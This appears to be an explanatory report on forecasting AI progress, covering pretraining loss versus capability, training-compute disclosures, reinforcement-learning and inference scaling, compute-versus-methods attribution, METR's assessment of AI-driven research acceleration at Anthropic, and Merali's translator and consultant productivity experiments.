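Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December 2026 and published the company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool and good for forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. But developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, receives a grade and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. This training can add a great deal of capability without changing the pretraining loss.

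His best evidence combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Small gaps between the index scores mean little, though 22 points is not small, because Anthropic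 obtained the scores under different test conditions, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

Lower loss still seems to bring more capability when the later training is similar, much as Du and colleagues found. In the table, GPT-4o is the fairer comparison for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 the long reasoning training that produced o1 and o3. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. It also does better on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, on which Transformer reports 69 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 49 per cent for GPT-4o.

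But the original GPT-4 scored only 31 per cent on that test, 18 points below GPT-4o, though their losses are nearly the same, at about 0.91 and 0.904. Either later training improved a great deal even before reasoning models, or the two losses aren't quite comparable.

The second possibility is plausible because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are 10 per cent longer on average, a model that predicts the text equally well will have 10 per cent more loss per token, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens. An improvement from 0.91 to 0.82 would then look like one from 0.91 to 0.90. Mowshowitz's blog reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens would solve the problem, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman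 has suggested doing so.

Comparisons between companies are harder still because each company measures loss on its own data. The exception is Microsoft, which tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. The model's loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Kaplan says that only the shapes of the curves can be compared between Anthropic and OpenAI.

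The losses of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then dropped quickly in 2026. METR estimates that loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but capability measures haven't sped up to match, as Radar Digital reports. Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI's progress up to 2025 came largely from reinforcement learning, which doesn't affect loss. The earlier rate was therefore very low, and almost any revival of pretraining would be a large multiple of it. OpenAI may also not have trained the new base models on tasks for long enough to get the full benefit. The published data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

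### How much compute the new models used

OpenAI published losses without the compute used to reach them. On the same day as Kaplan's reply, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took much less. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Growth of fourfold a year from there would put the largest runs at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP by mid-2026, but at least some of the most capable models used less than a quarter of that.

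Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. This is a problem for attempts to fit capability to compute, because the compute of closed models usually has to be estimated by outsiders. If the errors were the same for every company, they would shift the curve without changing its shape. But McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, an estimate based on capability will be too high for Anthropic in particular.

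He also concludes that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some highly capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP instead. A lower threshold covers more models, but it doesn't make compute a better predictor of what they can do.

METR also looked for the cause of the faster progress it had found at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute.

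### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

When OpenAI trained GPT-4, a forecaster could treat pretraining compute as nearly the only input. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how that changed. GPT-4.5 used about ten times more pretraining compute than its predecessor, but companies then concentrated on reinforcement learning, which led to o1, o3 and GPT-5.

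OpenAI had practical reasons for using less pretraining compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend of earlier GPT models. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that such a run would occupy at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, many of which were serving customers. Reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to get better results at the time.

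This change may explain the acceleration in capability measures. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that time horizons began growing 40 per cent faster that October. Both dates are near the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, five months after the earlier date, but that date is uncertain enough that the gap doesn't rule out the explanation.

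Companies seem to have made the change at different times. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) on METR's findings points out that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models stayed on their old trend until late 2025, when they too began improving about twice as fast. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes, each company sped up only once, and Anthropic's recent speed-up needn't come from AI helping with research, which METR thinks is its main cause. Kaplan's scores only partly fit this account, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained 10 points over 3.5 with almost no change in loss.

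Reinforcement learning needs its own scaling law because it trains models on a different kind of feedback. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it might write 10,000 tokens before getting a single grade of right or wrong, which contains at most one bit of information. However, the grade measures whether the model solved the problem, which people care about much more than whether it predicted the next token.

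Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) published one of the few detailed laws of this kind in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time and found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve in training compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model might start at 20 per cent, with a ceiling of 60 per cent, M at 10,000 chip-hours and B at 1. It would reach 40 per cent after 10,000 chip-hours, 56 per cent after 100,000 and just under 60 per cent after a million.

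When fitted to the earlier part of a 100,000 chip-hour run, the curve predicted the later part. But different training methods had different ceilings, so a forecaster can't apply the ceiling (A) from one company's method to another's. The curve also describes success on problems similar to those in training, which is narrower than general capability.

The other additional input is inference compute, which a model can use more of by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent. Extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the correct one. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program's tests, but nobody has an equally easy way to check a business plan.

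The OpenAI chart for o1 that Ord discussed allows a rough comparison of reinforcement learning and inference compute. It has a panel for each, with compute on a logarithmic axis without numbers. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy on the mathematics test from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the same improvement would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, if the line stayed straight over that range.

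Using those slopes and assuming that the gains simply add up, here is what a company could do with two tenfold increases in compute.

| Where the two tenfold increases go | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both to reinforcement learning | 30 points |
| One to each | 45 points |
| Both to inference | 60 points |

Inference adds a cost every time the model answers a question, so the option in the last row isn't necessarily the best choice. More training is usually worthwhile if the model will be heavily used, but a rare, very valuable problem can justify an enormous amount of inference.

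*GATE* treats a hundredfold increase in inference compute as equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. On OpenAI's chart, the same increase is equivalent to a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The figures don't contradict each other, because *GATE* doesn't separate reinforcement learning from pretraining, but they show that the equivalence depends heavily on the kind of training.

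Past data is hard to interpret because companies rarely say how they divide their compute, and they divide it according to what they expect to work best. If pretraining compute stays flat while capability rises, the company may only have had a better use for its chips that year. After GPT-4.5 came out, the former OpenAI research chief Bob McGrew said he thought pretraining was no longer the best use of compute in 2025 but would become attractive again once the easy gains in reasoning ran out. OpenAI's falling losses in 2026 suggest that he was right about pretraining's return.

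### Can cheaper models catch up?

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue from the scaling law for loss that returns to compute diminish so strongly that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the best models, even if the richest companies keep increasing their compute much faster.

The Chinchilla formula shows how this could happen. Suppose two developers start with as much compute as Chinchilla was trained on and use the same methods, but the leader's compute quadruples each year while the follower's doubles.

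| Year | Leader's advantage in compute | Gap in loss | Follower's distance from the floor, relative to the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 0.038 | 1.2 times |
| 7 | 128 times | 0.061 | 2.1 times |
| 20 | 1 million times | 0.027 | 7.6 times |

The gap in loss grows for about seven years and then shrinks, although the leader's advantage in compute keeps doubling every year. Both developers are approaching the same floor, and the leader has less distance left to gain. (By year 20 the leader would need more compute than anyone is likely to have, so the last row only illustrates the formula.)

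The last column supports the opposite conclusion, because the follower's distance from the floor, as a multiple of the leader's, keeps growing. The argument therefore depends on whether equal reductions in loss are worth the same near the floor as they are far above it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use evidence from benchmarks and theoretical models to defend loss differences as a guide to important capabilities. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger leaps in intelligence as loss approaches the floor. If he is right, the gap in capability could keep growing while the gap in loss closes. A more accurate fit of the formula can't settle this, since even the position of the floor is uncertain.

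The formula also omits reinforcement learning and inference. These might help small developers, who can train an existing model on a narrow set of tasks. They could equally help large developers, who have the resources to train on more tasks and use more computing time for each answer.

Evidence since the paper is mixed. Microsoft reached a loss of 0.819, which shows that a second company could get close to a recent OpenAI model, but OpenAI had by then trained models with much lower losses. Those losses also fell rapidly during 2026, whereas losses near a floor would be expected to flatten. An earlier case looks better for models with smaller training budgets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "tens of millions" of dollars to train and, even without using its reasoning abilities, came close to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called probably the largest model in the world.

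However, Claude's success is usually credited to better training methods, whereas *Meek Models* is about the returns to compute when methods are the same. If Anthropic can keep its methods secret, a competitor with the same compute will remain behind, and so may one with considerably more. The data so far support only the weaker claim that more compute doesn't guarantee a more capable model, not the paper's claim that the leaders' advantage will disappear. But the paper's prediction is about the long run, so another few years of unequal progress wouldn't refute it.

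## How much of the progress comes from compute rather than better methods?

AI companies have increased their training compute almost every year, but they have also hired more researchers and improved their methods. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that revenue across the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

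When compute and methods improve together, a trend over time can't show which produced the gains. Suppose that each year a capability score rises by 14 points and training compute grows 4.5-fold, or 1.5 e-folds (one e-fold is multiplication by e, about 2.72). A forecaster who credits compute with the entire gain concludes that each e-fold adds 9.3 points. Another forecaster thinks better methods add 7 points a year regardless of compute, which leaves 4.7 points per e-fold. Both accounts fit the past equally well. But if companies stopped increasing their compute, the first forecaster would predict no further progress and the second would predict 7 points a year.

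Compute and methods have improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Economists call this an identification problem. Solving it requires a case in which one changed and the other didn't, so another ten years of the same trends wouldn't help.

Researchers can rarely separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Epoch AI links the acceleration of 2024 to the arrival of reasoning models, but within the same few months companies also increased inference compute and used more reinforcement learning. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses a jump by a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in 2026 and which was far ahead of the trend. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credited the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI, but it kept the details secret. The post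 lists extra training compute as another likely factor, but nobody outside Anthropic has the data to determine how much each factor contributed.

Compute and methods also affect each other. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments, which researchers use to find better methods. Compute therefore accounts for a larger share of progress if we count the methods that companies could find only by running experiments. Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more compute.

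### Treating better methods as extra compute

Most estimates rely on an assumption about how compute and methods combine. Write T for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. If researchers halve the compute required, A doubles. The effective-compute assumption is that

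capability = F(A × T)

for some function F. Only the product matters, so doubling A has exactly the same effect as doubling T, for small models and large ones alike.

This makes the identification problem much easier. A researcher can compare models that one company built with the same methods but different amounts of compute to learn how capability responds to T. Capability is assumed to respond to A in the same way. The researcher then calculates how much effective compute must have grown to explain the rise in capability, divides by the growth in training compute, and attributes the rest to methods.

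Drawing on Epoch AI's work, Cunningham and colleagues use a rate of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each e-fold increase in effective compute. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, effective compute must have grown by 14 / 6.5 = 2.15 e-folds a year, or about 8.6-fold. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, better methods account for the remaining factor of 1.9. If training compute was flat, they account for all of the 8.6-fold growth. Flat compute is an extreme case, but slow growth is more plausible than it used to be because Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

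Applied to earlier models, the same arithmetic implies that methods lost nearly half their efficiency every year, which is absurd. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best score among models without reasoning training rose by only 6 points a year. At 6.5 points per e-fold, this means effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, while training compute grew 4.5-fold.

At least one of the inputs must be wrong for that period. Training compute may have grown more slowly for those models, or 6.5 points per e-fold may be too many. Scores in Epoch AI's table provide a rough check on the 6.5 figure. Meta trained the three Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so their compute differs roughly in proportion to their number of parameters. The largest model has 405 billion parameters and scores 129.0, and the smallest has 8 billion and scores 115.4. That is a gain of 13.6 points over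 3.9 e-folds of compute, or 3.5 points per e-fold. This is only one family, and the 90 per cent interval for the smallest model's score runs from 104 to 121. But for the same growth in compute, using 3.5 instead of 6.5 would cut the gain attributed to compute by almost half.

| | At 6.5 points per e-fold | At 3.5 points per e-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in effective compute, reasoning models | 8.6 times | 55 times |
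| Part due to methods if training compute grew 4.5-fold | 1.9 times | 12 times |
| Part due to methods if training compute was flat | 8.6 times | 55 times |
| Annual growth in effective compute, earlier models | 2.5 times | 5.6 times |
| Part due to methods if training compute grew 4.5-fold | 0.6 times | 1.2 times |

Changing the response by a factor of less than two changes the estimate for methods more than sixfold, because the response is in an exponent. "Methods" here includes everything other than training compute that raised scores, such as letting models reason for longer before they answer.

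### The published estimates

Cunningham and colleagues compile several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate an improvement of about threefold a year for pretraining. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold for the whole training process, and a 2026 estimate by Ho is tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) find that pretraining efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading models.

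The last column of the table gives shares of logarithmic growth, because the contributions of compute and better methods multiply. The shares are based on the assumption that training compute grew 4.5-fold a year.

| Estimate | Covers | Annual gain in efficiency | Methods' share of the growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3 times | 42% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole training process | 3.5 times | 45% |
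| Ho (2026) | Whole training process | 10 times | 60% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Pretraining | 1.5 times | 21% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | Pretraining | 2.5 times | 38% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Pretraining figures leave out the gains from reinforcement learning, such as those that took OpenAI from GPT-4o to o3. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that the compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell about 700-fold by 2026. That is roughly 2.5-fold a year, close to the other pretraining figures.

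The estimate from Whitfill and colleagues covers more but is very uncertain. They start with METR's time horizons, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. From models built with the same methods, they estimate that one per cent more training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45 per cent. For horizons to double every seven months, effective compute must therefore have grown about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, so better methods contributed the remaining factor of about 3.5. Their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

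Changing the estimate of progress in methods from threefold to tenfold a year also means changing at least one other figure in the forecast. Tenfold progress in methods and 4.5-fold growth in compute would raise effective compute 45-fold a year. At 6.5 points per e-fold, the Epoch index would rise by about 25 points a year instead of 14. Ho's 2026 estimate fits much better with the smaller gain per e-fold from the Llama models.

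Taken together, the estimates make it unlikely that either compute or methods contributed negligibly. A range of roughly 30 to 70 per cent for methods seems reasonable, since the confidence interval of Whitfill and colleagues implies almost exactly that. Commentators who follow the companies closely tend towards the top of that range. *My picture of the present in AI*, for example, gives a guess of perhaps 60 or 80 per cent. Ali Merali attributes 56 per cent of the gains in an experiment on professional work to compute and 44 per cent to methods.

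### When the value of a method depends on scale

The result from Gundlach and colleagues poses a more basic problem than disagreement about rates, because it implies that A has no single value. If methods improve 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for large ones, five years of progress amounts to a factor of 7.6 for small models and 98 for large ones. Capability therefore can't depend only on A × T.

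Suppose a new training method is no better than the old one at 10^20 FLOP, but its advantage grows with scale. To match it, the old method needs twice as much compute at 10^21 FLOP, four times as much at 10^22, and 32 times as much at 10^25. A company that moves from the old method at 10^20 FLOP to the new one at 10^25 uses 100,000 times as much compute, but the old method would have needed 3.2 million times as much to achieve the same gain. It is unclear how much of this gain to credit to the method, because the method would have given no advantage without the extra compute.

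Adding the method first gives it no credit, because it saves nothing at 10^20 FLOP, and gives compute credit for the full factor of 3.2 million. Adding compute first gives compute credit for a factor of 100,000 and the method credit for a factor of 32. Neither order is more correct. The gain from using both is larger than the separate gains combined, which no percentage split can show.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such scale dependence would undermine their estimate of how capability responds to methods. They took that estimate from scaling laws, which measure how capability responds to compute, and the two responses are equal only if efficiency gains are the same at every scale. They recommend measuring efficiency at several scales, which nobody outside the companies can easily do for the largest models.

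If new methods help mainly in very large training runs, companies that stop enlarging their runs will lose part of the benefit of later research as well as the benefit of the extra compute.

### Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's slowdown model

In November 2025 Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried to calculate what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizons, using a model in which compute also drives the improvement of methods. It has two equations. The first is the effective-compute assumption, with H for the time horizon:

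H = F(A × T)

The second has the same form as *GATE*'s rule for software efficiency, but with the compute that companies spend on experiments, E, in place of research spending:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

If compute for experiments (E) grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency (A) settles where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, at present growth rates, efficiency growth takes only months to settle at this rate.

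They next assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, so both grow at the same rate g. Effective compute then grows at (1 + λ/β) × g, and the time horizon grows at

γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the elasticity of the horizon to training compute with methods held fixed. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Inside the model, that can happen only if γ was constant, which means that F is a power law. If it stays constant, the growth rate of horizons stays proportional to that of compute.

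An appendix to their paper puts γ at 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Multiplying 0.454 by (1 + 0.95) gives an exponent of 0.885. If compute grows fourfold a year, horizons grow 3.4-fold (4^0.885) and double about every seven months, in line with METR's trend. If compute only doubles each year, horizons grow 1.85-fold and take about 14 months to double.

In this example, better methods account for almost half of progress, because efficiency gains contribute 0.95 of every 1.95 units of growth in effective compute. But growth in compute causes all of the progress, since it is the model's only source of better methods. A finding that methods produced half the gains therefore doesn't imply that half the gains would continue if compute stopped growing.

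Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Methods hardly vary within each family, so comparing models within a family avoids the historical trend's confounding of compute with better methods. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured those of the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR normally does. If the model is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope in both.

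The lines had similar slopes but flattened at the top. A single slope, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, explained 90.6 per cent of the variation across 30 data points. Some of the flattening could be because Meta trained every Llama model on the same text, which uses compute inefficiently for some model sizes. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 94.9 per cent.

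Whitfill and colleagues don't regard this as decisive. The test also holds methods fixed, so it measures γ but provides no evidence about λ/β. Nearly half of the predicted effect of a slowdown depends on experiments producing better methods, which the test doesn't measure.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030. In these projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI would then reach a 50 per cent success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. The delay for an 80 per cent success rate on the same tasks would be seven years. The delays are longer for harder milestones because AI reaches them after the slowdown has begun.

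If researchers' labour also contributes to better methods, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The delays depend more on the shape of F. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as compute rises, which fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, the delay for one-week tasks increased from two years to seven.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experimental compute limits research, so AI systems in their model can't speed up the discovery of methods by doing research themselves. They acknowledge that this rules out a self-reinforcing acceleration in software, and that their forecasts hold only until one begins.

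### What METR found at Anthropic

A year later, METR looked for this kind of effect. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as before.

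This is based on the growth of Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Thezvi, which quotes the report at length, gives an increase of 1.9 times since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that adding newer, unreleased models raised it.

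The result depends on how one analyses the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analytical choices, and only 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. METR itself warns that the index covers tasks with checkable answers and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration.

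METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Compute kept growing at its usual rate and may still have contributed to progress, while capability grew about twice as fast as usual. The finding covers only training, so in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, faster growth in compute for experiments could still explain some of the change.

METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research causes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, although other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

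This attribution has weaker support than the acceleration itself. Anthropic's employees told METR that AI mostly helps people do research instead of doing it alone. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

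There is more objective data on programming. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models and found with each that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

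A large gain in researchers' productivity produces a smaller gain in the pace of AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated at an earlier stage that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better methods, and better methods are only one source of progress. METR's figure is therefore surprising, though possible if AI now helps with much more than engineering.

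Outsiders can't examine the evidence closely. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of that material had several plausible interpretations. METR's team had some disagreement too, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

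The one-off switch to large-scale reinforcement learning could still explain part of the speed-up. On balance, the evidence supports a real speed-up at Anthropic and some contribution from AI, but the 80 per cent figure is a judgement that readers mostly cannot check.

### Why feedback makes past trends unreliable

Suppose METR is roughly right about the acceleration, and that before it, training compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold. Those rates equal 1.39 and 1.25 e-folds a year, or 2.64 in total. Doubling the rate of progress requires 5.28 e-folds of effective compute a year. If training compute still contributes 1.39, better methods must contribute 3.89, about three times as much as before.

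The slowdown forecast divides past growth in horizons by past growth in compute and applies that ratio to the future. In this example the ratio has doubled, although capability responds to compute as it did before. Someone who fits the new ratio and still attributes all progress to compute would conclude that compute has twice the effect it used to, when the extra progress came from AI doing research.

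The mistake matters most in forecasts of a slowdown. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, the fitted ratio implies that progress halves. But if methods kept improving at their new rate, effective compute would grow by 4.59 e-folds a year instead of 5.28, and progress would slow by only 13 per cent.

That smaller figure could hold only at first. AI systems that do research need compute both to run and to conduct experiments. Slower progress would also mean less capable AI systems to help with the following year's research, so the effect of the slowdown would grow over time. How fast it would grow depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research. Data from 2019 to 2025 provide very little evidence about this because AI contributed so little to research for most of that period.

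Forecasters also cannot measure AI's effect on its own development once and treat it as fixed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the 12-fold productivity gain in Anthropic's polls was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Neither figure reliably measures the size of the gain, but the increase suggests that AI's contribution was still changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback is probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration without growth in compute or other inputs, but that it appears to be getting stronger.

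Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI improves only some of the algorithms used in training. If training has two necessary steps that each take half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total compute falls from 1 to 0.55, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Making that step another ten times as efficient reduces the total only to 0.505. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow sharply unless AI also began to improve the other step. Forecasts extrapolated from either the fast period or the years before it would therefore be wrong.

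A faster feedback loop in AI research might not bring faster gains for everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI research, such as optimising code against a clear target, from the broad abilities that raise economic output, and the loop requires only the narrow ones. METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic mainly on well-specified tasks, so the same year of research could have doubled progress on those tasks while adding much less to what AI can do in an ordinary job.

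## What do experiments show about capability and people's work?

Very few experiments have tested how capability affects people's work by giving them AI models of different strength and comparing how much they get done. Researchers usually give an AI tool to one group of workers and not to another, which measures the effect of having access to AI. A forecast that starts from compute requires an estimate of the effect of capability, meaning how much more people get done when a better model replaces the one they already have.

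Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write without AI, 40 minutes with last year's model and 38 with this year's. This year's model saves 37 per cent of the time compared with no AI, but only 5 per cent compared with last year's model. Researchers also can't convert the effect of access to AI into an elasticity with respect to compute, because going from no compute to some compute is an infinite percentage change.

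### Thirteen models for 300 translators

The Yale economist Ali Merali avoided this problem by assigning models to people at random. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), he recruited 300 professional translators on freelance websites to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each text took about ten minutes without AI. Everyone translated one text alone as a test of skill, then five more either alone or with one of 13 language models. They did 1,800 tasks in total, about 1,400 of them with AI. Participants got $10 for completing the experiment and another $2 for each text that three experienced translators graded at least 6 out of 7 on average.

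Access to any of the models cut translators' average time from 601 seconds to 414, or by 31 per cent (the access effect). Merali then compared the models with one another and found that translators took 12.3 per cent less time for each tenfold increase in training compute. Their grades also rose by a quarter of a point (0.18 standard deviations), and their earnings per minute, including bonuses, rose by 16.1 per cent.

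The result for time converts into an elasticity as follows:

ln(1 − 0.123) / ln(10) = −0.131 / 2.303 = −0.057

One per cent more training compute therefore reduces the time by about 0.057 per cent. A hundredfold increase in compute reduces it by 23 per cent (100^(−0.057) = 0.77), so a translator could do 30 per cent more work in an hour. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that increase takes a little over three years.

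The 12.3 per cent comes from fitting a straight line to time in seconds, which gives a saving of 51 seconds on an average of 414. Merali also fitted a line to the logarithm of time, which suits a constant elasticity better. This gives a saving of about 9 per cent per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 15 per cent. The corresponding elasticity is −0.041, so 100 times the compute saves 17 per cent.

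A hundredfold increase in training compute covers nearly the whole range of the 13 models that Merali tested. The largest was trained with about 10^25 FLOP, and the set included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. Merali scheduled the trial for July and August of that year in his registry entry, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2024). Applying the elasticity to larger models assumes that each further tenfold increase in compute will save the same share of the time. This could overstate the savings, because a translator still has to read the text, or understate them, because the translator's time would fall to almost nothing if clients accepted the model's version unread.

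Merali also found that slower translators gained more. A tenfold increase in compute cut the time per text by 21.1 per cent for translators who had been slow on the first text and by 4.9 per cent for the fast ones. These percentages seem to exaggerate the difference, because he appears to have divided both savings (90 and 21 seconds) by the same average time, although his regression table implies that the slow group took about six minutes longer per text. As shares of each group's own average time, the savings are roughly 15 and 9 per cent.

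### What the randomisation secures

If translators chose their own models, better translators might choose better models, and differences in their work would partly reflect their own skill. Randomisation prevents this because, with enough people in each group, translators given a strong model should be about as skilled as those given a weak one.

Merali could randomise which model each person used, but not how much compute had been used to train each model. Models trained with more compute often also come out later, from companies with better data and methods, and those advantages may account for part of the 12.3 per cent. The historical trend has the same identification problem, with a series of years instead of 13 models. Recruiting another thousand translators would make the estimate of each model's effect more precise, but the effect of compute would still have to be estimated from only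 13 models. An experiment with models from a single family, such as Meta's three Llama 3.1 models, would come much closer to varying compute alone.

The result also depends on outsiders' estimates of the closed models' compute. For example, if the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too high, the fitted line is probably too flat.

### Consultants, data analysts and managers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a second paper with the same main title, applied the design to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average. One was to correct a junior analyst's report using two long documents from the International Monetary Fund, and others involved interpreting statistical tests or drawing up a project schedule. The 13 models ranged from Llama 2, released in 2023, to GPT-5, released in August 2025. People used them through a chat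 window, and the models had hardly any access to tools.

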